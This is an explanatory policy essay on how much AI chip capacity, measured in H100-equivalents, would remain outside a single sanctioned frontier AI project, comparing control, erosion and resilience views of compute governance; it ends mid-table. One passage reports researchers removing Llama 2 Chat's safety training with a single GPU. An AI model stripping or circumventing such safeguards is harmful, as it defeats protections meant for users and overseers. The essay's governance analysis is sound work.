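# How much AI computing would lie outside a single sanctioned frontier project, and who holds it

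## What counts as AI computing stock, and what lies outside a project

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, and developing them takes very large numbers of specialized chips. Some proposals for governing the technology would let only one national or international organization, called a sanctioned project, do that work. But most of the world's AI chips already belong to others, and those chips would still exist after a project was founded. The outside stock is the usable hardware that the project would not control. A monopoly on frontier AI might hold if this stock is small or easy to supervise, but it may be mainly nominal if the stock is large and hard to find.

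### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the model. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does very many of these operations at once. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind; others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Engineers rate a chip by its FLOP per second and measure a training run by its total FLOP.

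Simply counting chips gives a poor picture of computing power, because chips differ so much. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organization that tracks the industry, puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those units but some two-thirds of the computing capacity. Hence the custom of converting every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

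H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The divisor is the H100's rating. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. A chip can calculate faster when each number uses fewer binary digits. "Dense" excludes the higher ratings manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

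Older chips count for less under the same formula. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists 147,645 Nvidia A100s shipped in the first quarter of 2022, equivalent to 46,554 H100e. Its figures give the approximate rates below, with the TPUv7 rate added from Epoch's example.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 | Google | 0.06 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
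| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.8 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |

The Ascend figure is less certain than the others because You et al. could not find a published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumed it was twice the 16-bit rating.

Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format over 16 or 4 bits because developers now use it widely for inference and the major laboratories also use it for training. The choice usually makes little difference, since a chip's peak speed tends to double when the precision halves. It makes some difference at 4 bits, where Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are much faster than the H100's generation, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out.

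### What the unit leaves out

Epoch calls H100e an "imperfect proxy", and the imperfections matter more for some questions than for others.

Memory is the clearest example of what a count in H100e leaves out. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read much of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory, yet both count as one H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200, against 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

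Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in a November 2026 entry that, across the whole stock, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agentic inference index covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If newer hardware is that much better per H100e, a stock of older chips is less useful for this work than its H100e total suggests.

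The usefulness of a stock of chips also depends on the links between them. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results repeatedly, and a chip sits idle while it waits for the others. You et al. describe networking equipment as vitally important for building clusters but leave it out of their chip counts. A thousand H100s therefore count as 1,000 H100e whether they are in one hall with fast connections or in a thousand different buildings, although the first arrangement is far more useful for a frontier training run.

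Software adds a smaller penalty. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model trained on one kind of chip may not run well on another without further work, so a mixed collection of hardware is harder to use than a uniform one of the same size.

Operations per second are still the best single measure of an AI chip's usefulness, and H100e works well enough for comparing the holdings of two cloud companies. For old or scattered hardware, an H100e figure is better read as an upper limit on what the hardware can do.

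### Sold, installed, working and usable

Almost every public figure for the world's AI computing stock is an estimate of chips *sold*, including the total of more than 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Chip designers seldom disclose how many chips they ship, so Epoch AI mostly infers the numbers. For Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPUs, it divides revenue or spending by estimated prices. The upper end of most of the resulting 90 percent intervals is about twice the lower end.

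The model's estimates have had one decent outside check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and, in effect, 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. The model's estimates were reasonably close, at 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The January 2026 revision of the TPU estimate is less reassuring. New assumptions about which TPU versions Google had been buying, and at what margin, raised the estimated computing power by 36 percent but the number of chips by only about 5 percent.

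Chips are sold before they are *installed*. Chip companies book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Assembly and delivery to the final owner take time, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes weeks or months more to get a cluster running. Chips also sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply a site with power. In January 2026 You and colleagues thought it very likely that Amazon had obtained a million Trainium2 chips for its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, but they could not confirm that all of them were running.

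This lag matters because the world's stock is growing so quickly. It roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it grew smoothly at that pace, a one-month lag would mean that about 9 percent of all computing power ever sold was not yet running, and a three-month lag would mean about 24 percent.

Chips also wear out, fail or become too expensive to power, so fewer are working than were installed. You et al. assume a typical life of three to six years but do not subtract retirements. That is reasonable while sales are growing this fast, because most of the stock is too young to have retired. But if a sanctioned project took all new production, the outside stock would stop growing and start to age, and within a few years retirements could become the main cause of changes in its size.

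Whether a working chip is usable depends on the task. Epoch's overview of AI chips gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, the chip generally keeps working, but on other jobs. Developers moved on because newer chips gave them more computation per dollar and per watt, so 3.9 years is not a technical limit. Someone with no access to newer chips might accept the electricity bill and keep training on old ones.

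### Owner, user and location

OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. It rents computing power, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, the largest US data-center companies (the others are Amazon, Google and Meta). CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. When Epoch AI counts chips by owner, it lists the ones OpenAI trains its models on under the companies that rent them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate count by user, and adding the two together would count the same chips twice.

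Epoch treats the company that appears to control a chip as its owner, though a data-center developer or outside investors may hold part of the legal title.

AI computing hardware is not always in the same country as its owner or user. US companies commonly build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database was in the United States, but cautioned that this does not show who uses them, since many are available remotely through the cloud. Location probably matters most when a government wants to shut a cluster down, because police and inspectors work within borders, but to learn what the cluster is computing, the government has to ask the owner or the user.

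### Forms a sanctioned project could take

The most explicit proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), describes a new international laboratory housed in a single, highly secure facility. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation, and a moratorium among its member states would forbid such training by anyone else. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, chosen with the frontier models of 2023 in mind. One H100 running at its peak 8-bit rate would take about 16 years to perform that much computation, and a thousand would take about six days. Real training runs would take longer because they don't keep their chips at peak speed.

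MAGIC would not collect the world's existing chips. Member states would order cloud providers to block training runs above the limit, monitor the supply of new chips, and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Smaller, narrow AI models could continue as before. On its first day, MAGIC might therefore leave nearly all existing hardware outside, and the arrangement would depend on supervising how other people use it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the limit would have to fall as better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and each cut would require monitoring more of the outside stock. They do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

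An international project need not include every country. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research group Forethought, focuses on a coalition of democratic countries that includes the United States, and tentatively prefers it to a US-only government project, regulated private enterprise or a project led by the United Nations. Forethought also accepts, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, that such a coalition would be less likely than a UN project to include China. If China did not join, its chips would lie outside the project, as would those of any other country that stayed out.

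Existing laboratories could also merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* assesses centralizing Western development, which a merger of the leading Western laboratories would do. Its best guess, offered with considerable doubt, is that centralization would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A merger would also bring in less hardware than one might expect. If OpenAI joined, the project would gain its staff, models and rental contracts, but Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would still own the chips. The project would control those chips until the contracts ended, and the chips would then return to the outside stock.

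A national project could go further and take over private data centers. Taking over the hyperscalers' own data centers would shrink the outside stock far more than a merger of laboratories would, at least for chips within the government's jurisdiction. The best-known call for a national effort came in a 2024 report by a commission that advises the US Congress on China. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes its recommendation of "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, which falls short of a plan to seize private data centers. Talk of nationalization has so far been more speculative. In early 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought about the government nationalizing AI companies but that it did not seem very likely on the current path, according to press reports that SoylentNews reposted. The same reports say the US Defense Department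 threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, another leading developer. That law lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts for critical goods.

### The accounting identity

For any of these forms, the size of the outside stock at a given date follows from one line of arithmetic, with every term in H100e:

outside stock = chips sold − chips retired − the project's chips + hardware the sales data omit

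The project's chips are the working chips it controls. Counting a failed chip in its data center as one of them would subtract that chip from the total twice, once as failed and once as the project's. Chips that have been sold but not yet installed stay in the total, since their owners can install them later.

The last term covers the chips that You and colleagues leave out. They track only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and their records begin in 2022 at the earliest. They also exclude chips for self-driving cars, inventory that Nvidia has not yet delivered, and gaming graphics cards, some of which people use for AI.

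Two kinds of Nvidia hardware do not belong in that last term, or not in full, because the sales total already includes them. The first is the L40, a lower-grade data-center chip. The records don't list it separately, but they include its revenue, converted into H100s, so adding L40s would count that revenue twice. The second is chips smuggled into China, which Nvidia sold to somebody before they crossed the border. Smuggling doesn't change the total, but it does change who holds the chips and how hard they are to find.

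## Three views on whether the outside stock can be controlled

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether anyone could control the chips outside a sanctioned project. Some think a coalition of governments could, because AI chips are physical objects made by very few suppliers and kept mostly in large data centers (the "control" view). Others agree that governments could control most of the chips, but expect the rest to do more every year as methods improve, so that control would work only for a limited time (the "erosion" view). A third group thinks exclusion would fail or not be worth its downsides, and would rather make society harder to harm (the "resilience" view).

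The camps overlap. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are co-authors of the main early statements of both the control view and the erosion view. Most of the authors were writing about training limits, treaties or access to AI models, rather than the chips that would remain outside a monopoly project, so applying their arguments to those chips requires a further inference.

### Control: nobody can copy a chip

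AI developers need computing power (compute), data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared these inputs and concluded that compute is the easiest to regulate. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. By contrast, two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect it to shut out a user.

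The argument rests on three properties besides this excludability. First, large-scale AI computing is easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Second, computing power is easy to quantify, since inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Third, the supply chain is extremely concentrated. In early 2024 one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU designs.

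Governments could also leave nearly every phone, laptop and car alone, because controls would target only data-center AI chips. By the same paper's estimate, these were less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

This is a good case that compute is easier to control than the alternatives, but a weaker one that someone could control nearly all of the *existing* stock, which Sastry and colleagues don't claim. A concentrated supply chain helps most with chips that TSMC has yet to make, and offers little more than sales records for a chip made in 2023. They also recommend exempting consumer hardware, and concede that many AI capabilities, including risky ones, will come within reach of "ungovernable" compute as hardware and software improve.

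Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose controlling the existing stock directly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are on course to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would halt that work everywhere instead of reserving it for one project. This is the hardest case for controlling hardware, because without a sanctioned project every chip is part of the outside stock.

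Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth hunting for even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They don't trust voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also don't think technical fixes can replace a search, since an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to install new firmware.

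The point about firmware also matters for Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for international control. Aguirre proposes that chip holders report their computation to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that a verification system in the hardware report to it as well. That could work well for future chips, but somebody would first have to find the older ones and add the system to them.

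Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. Frontier AI still required thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and large secret state facilities probably did not exist. They are much less hopeful about the politics and admit that the will to sign such a treaty is missing. They also think partial coverage would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

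### Erosion: a small remainder gains power each year

In 2017, training a program to classify the images in a standard test set, ImageNet, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to introduce a simple model of how AI capabilities spread:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

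Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training. The state of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations, *b*, that money buys, and the state of algorithms, f_a, determines what performance, *p*, those operations produce. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), which benefits the biggest spenders too.

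Suppose a dangerous capability requires a certain level of performance. The largest developer reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows some years later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest developer is far ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest users of compute addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

A sanctioned project would change this model in one important way. If the project took all new production, everyone else would be stuck with old chips, and f_h would stop improving for them. Only f_a would still help. That is a real gain for the control view, but algorithms alone improve quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a remainder equal to a fraction *r* of the original stock could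 train what the whole stock could have trained at the start after

years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln 3

This comes to 2.1 years for a remainder of 10 percent, 4.2 years for 1 percent, and 6.3 years for 0.1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the remainder adds only about two years.

A scattered remainder would probably need longer than these times. The formula assumes that its chips would work together as well as the original stock did and that none would wear out. It also assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace under tight control, but Sastry and colleagues note that much of this progress depends on compute, because researchers learn what works at scale from large experiments. On the other hand, progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of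 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

Even a thorough search could miss a lot of hardware in absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the outside stock is 10 million H100e. A search that found 99 percent of it would miss 100,000 H100e. If someone could gather those chips into one cluster and run them at their peak 8-bit rate, they would take less than an hour and a half to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for a single training run in both the MAGIC proposal and the draft treaty. That is a big assumption, since chips that have escaped a search are unlikely to be in one place.

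Some uses of AI need much less hardware than a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance, but also lists several other gaps. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, using a fraction of the computation. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers used $200 and a single GPU to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model that anyone could download. Searching for chips probably would not have prevented this.

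Computation at the point of use is another gap. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that letting a model compute for longer on each task can make it as capable as a model with far more training. A developer could therefore stay under a training limit and still match models trained beyond it. But the gains level off until researchers find ways to extend them, and Ord doubts that someone running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computation could make good use of most of it. Every task also needs the extra computation again, so a small holder of chips could probably provide it for a few important problems but not for a large service.

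Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time that oversight gives them. Leading developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they found. The developers could also use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before others exploited them with weaker models, and governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders before more people could design pathogens.

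Much of this depends on the leaders staying ahead. If the leading project paused for a long time, the access effect would continue and others would gradually catch up. A sanctioned project that kept advancing could keep its lead for much longer than one that stopped. Pilz and colleagues think a long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even then full control may remain "an elusive goal".

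### Resilience: put the effort into defenses

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against exclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and mostly under human control. They call any policy that limits the number of actors with powerful AI "nonproliferation", and a sanctioned project would be an extreme case of it.

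They think enforcement would fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training even a state-of-the-art model is insignificant for a state or a rich company. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, monitoring data centers becomes less practical, and governments would need ever harsher measures to keep up. So far the argument is close to that of Pilz and colleagues, but the policy conclusion is very different.

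The main difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor think trying to control the outside stock would itself do harm. If only a few organizations may build advanced AI, most of society ends up relying on the same few models, and a flaw in one exposes all its users at once. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at those few organizations would have the deep access that safety work requires. And the restriction fails if somebody leaks a model's weights.

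They also object on principle, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count the belief in catastrophic AI risk among these.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable, though at enormous cost, because bombs require enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. This directly contradicts the control view, since Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium.

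The uranium argument seems incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan support it by saying that the core techniques of AI are well known and that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. But the equipment for a well-known technique can still be scarce, which is roughly how Sastry and colleagues describe AI chips. The lag of a few months also reflects conditions in which many developers own or rent large clusters and some publish their models' weights, so it is weak evidence of how fast people with a small remainder of aging chips would catch up. The argument is much stronger for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies and running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

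How exclusion would affect the people who use the hardware is a separate question. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on AI companies cut off beneficial uses for the general public in order to stop a few bad actors. They don't discuss the stock of chips, but their objection easily extends to it, since most AI computing seems to go to running models (inference) rather than training them. Sastry and colleagues collect some old figures for inference's share: 60 percent of machine-learning energy use at Google in each year from 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80 to 90 percent from Nvidia and 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business. Much of this work presumably serves ordinary customers.

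Removing or disabling the chips would end those services. They could continue if the chips were only supervised, and the draft treaty would let people keep running existing models. The drawbacks would then be inspections, possible leaks of commercial secrets, and the loss of any better models the public would otherwise have had.

Supervisors would need a rule for telling permitted work from forbidden work, and most proposals set a threshold on training compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the thresholds in use at the time were shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. No deployed model then met the threshold in the US executive order on AI, and Hooker took this as a sign that the order addressed imagined future risks instead of present harms.

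Hooker's argument is about thresholds, not about whether anyone can control chips. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and additional ways of choosing which models to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler respond similarly to critics of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider thresholds imperfect and insufficient alone, but still one of the key tools available.

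Even a fixed compute threshold would take more work to enforce every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A working monopoly would presumably prevent most of these training runs, but the forecast gives some idea of how many developers might otherwise want to do them.

Instead of exclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor propose early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, support for defenders who adopt AI, and wide access to AI. Slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank summarize the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." He uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of useful applications through the economy. The 2026 essay acknowledges that the US government has so far done little of this. Resilience requires many agencies and industries to act together,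 while restricting a few companies may need only an order from the president.

### How the views answer one another

Better algorithms would weaken control of the outside stock, so Scher and colleagues argue that governments should restrict algorithm research too. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they say that without it ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to give some assurance that the restrictions were being followed.

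This answer is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the control view attractive. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability and algorithms low. A treaty that must suppress ideas as well as chips therefore depends partly on controlling the input that is hardest to detect. A ban on research might still slow progress considerably, but it would be difficult to verify that the research had stopped.

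Scher and colleagues object to the resilience view because they think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker so heavily that defense is impractical. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have a dangerous head start. Pilz and colleagues share part of this worry, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

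Kapoor and Narayanan reply that getting information is only one step in a biological attack. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can restrict those wherever the information came from. For software, they point out that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have been freely available and better than humans for years, and that defenders came to rely on them. They acknowledge that the transition was rough and that hospitals, schools and power grids remain poorly defended. Their reply is more convincing for known kinds of attack than for the entirely new technologies that Scher and colleagues fear from a superintelligence.

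Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrating AI in a few hands. Scher and colleagues share this worry but expect such concentration without a treaty, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivaled economic and military power. Their treaty would prevent everyone from building one. This defense would not cover a sanctioned project that continued to develop frontier AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to it in full.

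The erosion view draws on both of the others. Its supporters can reply to those who worry about every unmonitored chip that the largest clusters will probably produce the most dangerous models first, so monitoring them is worthwhile even if smaller holdings escape. They can reply to supporters of the resilience view that defenses take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention, but they expect the delay to be a few months. If it were several years, their case against exclusion would be somewhat weaker, though the objections about concentration and liberty would remain.

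No amount of data about chips would settle the whole dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a speculative risk. They accept that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI turned out to be a superintelligence, and they want governments to be ready to change course. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify their treaty. People who disagree this much about the danger will also disagree about how much intrusion and expense is reasonable.

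### Four questions of fact

Better information about the hardware could still settle a good part of the argument. Four questions matter most.

1. How much computing power would be outside the project? If the answer is a few percent of the world's stock, the project could expect to keep its lead for years by advancing faster than everyone else. If the answer is most of the stock, control depends on supervising other people's chips, and the cost to ordinary users becomes much more important.

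2. Who holds it? A few large companies with known data centers could supervise a great deal of hardware on a government's behalf. Millions of private owners could not, and neither could a government that refused to take part.

3. How much of it could anyone find? The control view needs a search that works against people who are hiding chips, including states. For the erosion view it may be enough to find the large clusters. If searches would miss even many of those, the resilience view gains the most.

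4. How small a remainder still matters? This depends on whether the danger lies in relative or absolute capability. If the project can use a more advanced system to defend against whatever others build, it can tolerate a fairly large remainder. If any system above some fixed level could cause a catastrophe, even a small remainder becomes dangerous once algorithms have improved enough, and the size of the remainder mainly determines how long that takes.

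## How much computing a sanctioned project would leave outside

At the end of 2025, a sanctioned project could have left between about 29 percent and nearly all of the world's AI computing outside its control. The share depends mostly on which kind of project is sanctioned. The underlying estimates are rough, but their errors are smaller than the differences between kinds of project. Almost all the estimates come from one organization, Epoch AI, so a flaw in its method would affect nearly every figure that follows.

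### From revenue to chips

Epoch infers Nvidia's chip sales from its revenue. For each chip model, the calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is roughly:

chips sold = computing revenue × share from hardware × share from that model ÷ average price

Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into computing and networking, and Epoch uses only the computing part. A little of that revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch treats 95 to 99 percent of it as hardware. Epoch uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to estimate how sales divided between chip models, and takes prices from press and analyst reports.

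In the year that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Suppose that 97 percent of it came from hardware, that Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) accounted for 80 percent of that, and that they sold for $28,200 each, Epoch's middle value for 2024. Nvidia would then have sold about 2.8 million Hoppers. Epoch's full quarterly model gives 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

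Because each of these inputs is uncertain, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for every input from a plausible range (for the 2024 Hopper price, $25,000 to $32,000), calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results are the interval. For the B300, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the simulation gives 1.37 million H100e sold in the third quarter of 2025, with an interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

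Price is probably the weakest input. Nvidia's chief executive put the revenue from 4 million Hoppers at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch's own revenue split attributes about $126 billion to Hoppers, which at that price would mean 5 million chips. Epoch suspects that the difference is partly rounding and partly revenue from servers, and it raised its price assumptions to allow for this.

Google's TPUs need a different approach, because until 2026 Google was their only buyer. It gets them from Broadcom, which does much of the detailed design. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65 percent of that came from custom processors, and Google probably paid about 90 percent of the custom processor revenue, or $12 billion. To convert that spending into a number of chips, Epoch estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated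 manufacturing cost. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would cost Google $2,500 if Broadcom's gross margin were 60 percent. For the TPUv7, this method gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm estimates $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50 percent more chips.

Epoch had the most difficulty estimating Amazon's chips. Its January 2026 estimate relied mainly on satellite images and company statements about two large campuses, and a note in its data table reads "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M". Amazon then disclosed that the number was a little over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the resulting cut, in March 2026, from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The difference is roughly 0.7 million H100e, or about 5 percent of the world total at the time. An error of that size is tolerable in the world total, but it shows how far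 off an estimate for one company can be, even when its largest sites are visible in satellite images.

Epoch combines outside analysts' figures for Huawei. It has also added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer whose 2025 sales were less than 30,000 H100e. It still leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch believes these together make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock, based on fairly light research and the reasoning that a much larger seller would have attracted attention. If so, the totals below are at most about 2 million H100e too low for the end of 2025.

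### The world total, brought up to date

Epoch AI's total for global AI computing capacity, published on January 8, 2026, is more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Chips with that much capacity would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption. Epoch AI estimates that servers, cooling and other overheads roughly double the chips' power draw.

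The January total did not cover all of 2025, because its Nvidia data ended on October 26 and its Broadcom data on November 2. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay by Josh You, could give a total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of December. Most of the increase therefore reflects two more months of sales rather than a change in method.

Sales have kept growing since, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. An earlier fit by Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 Epoch AI split the period in two and found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant,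 and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026.

A total for September 2026 has to be an extrapolation. Epoch's figures imply that about 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025 (20 million by December, less 16 million by September). If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's sales were *k* = 2.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.26 times those of the quarter before, and

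total sold by September 2026 = 20 + 4 × (k + k² + k³) ≈ 39 million H100e

The starting figure of 4 million is the difference between two rounded numbers, so it could easily be off by half a million or more. If it were 4.5 million, the total would be 42 million. The growth rate matters less. With a starting figure of 4 million, the total is 37 million if growth is twofold a year and 41 million if it is threefold.

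Two other figures support a total of around 40 million H100e. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, capacity would have grown from 16 million H100e to about 42 million. Another entry puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e. Epoch's January table lists about 0.8 million for the same quarter of 2025, so TPU shipments also grew about 2.5-fold.

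### How many of the chips were running

Not all of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in use. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, only those sold by September, about 16 million H100e, were running in December. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running.

Good evidence on the lag is scarce. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Server assembly often adds to that time. Epoch AI uses a range of one and a half to six months in its models. Problems with a new product can also delay installations across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months, even after cloud companies had received them.

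A single typical lag also ignores the spread between fast and slow installations. Epoch gives the extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest go into use almost at once. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in a year, a uniform one-year lag would imply that 6.7 million were running. In Epoch's case, 11 million would be running, because a third of the chips added that year would already be in use. The real spread is surely smaller, but it gives some reason to prefer 16 million to 12 million.

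### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for December 2025 that help estimate how much of the running stock a project made up of existing laboratories would bring with it. They cover the chips that five frontier developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns them.

| Developer | Computing used (million H100e) | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
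|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | its own disclosure of electrical power |
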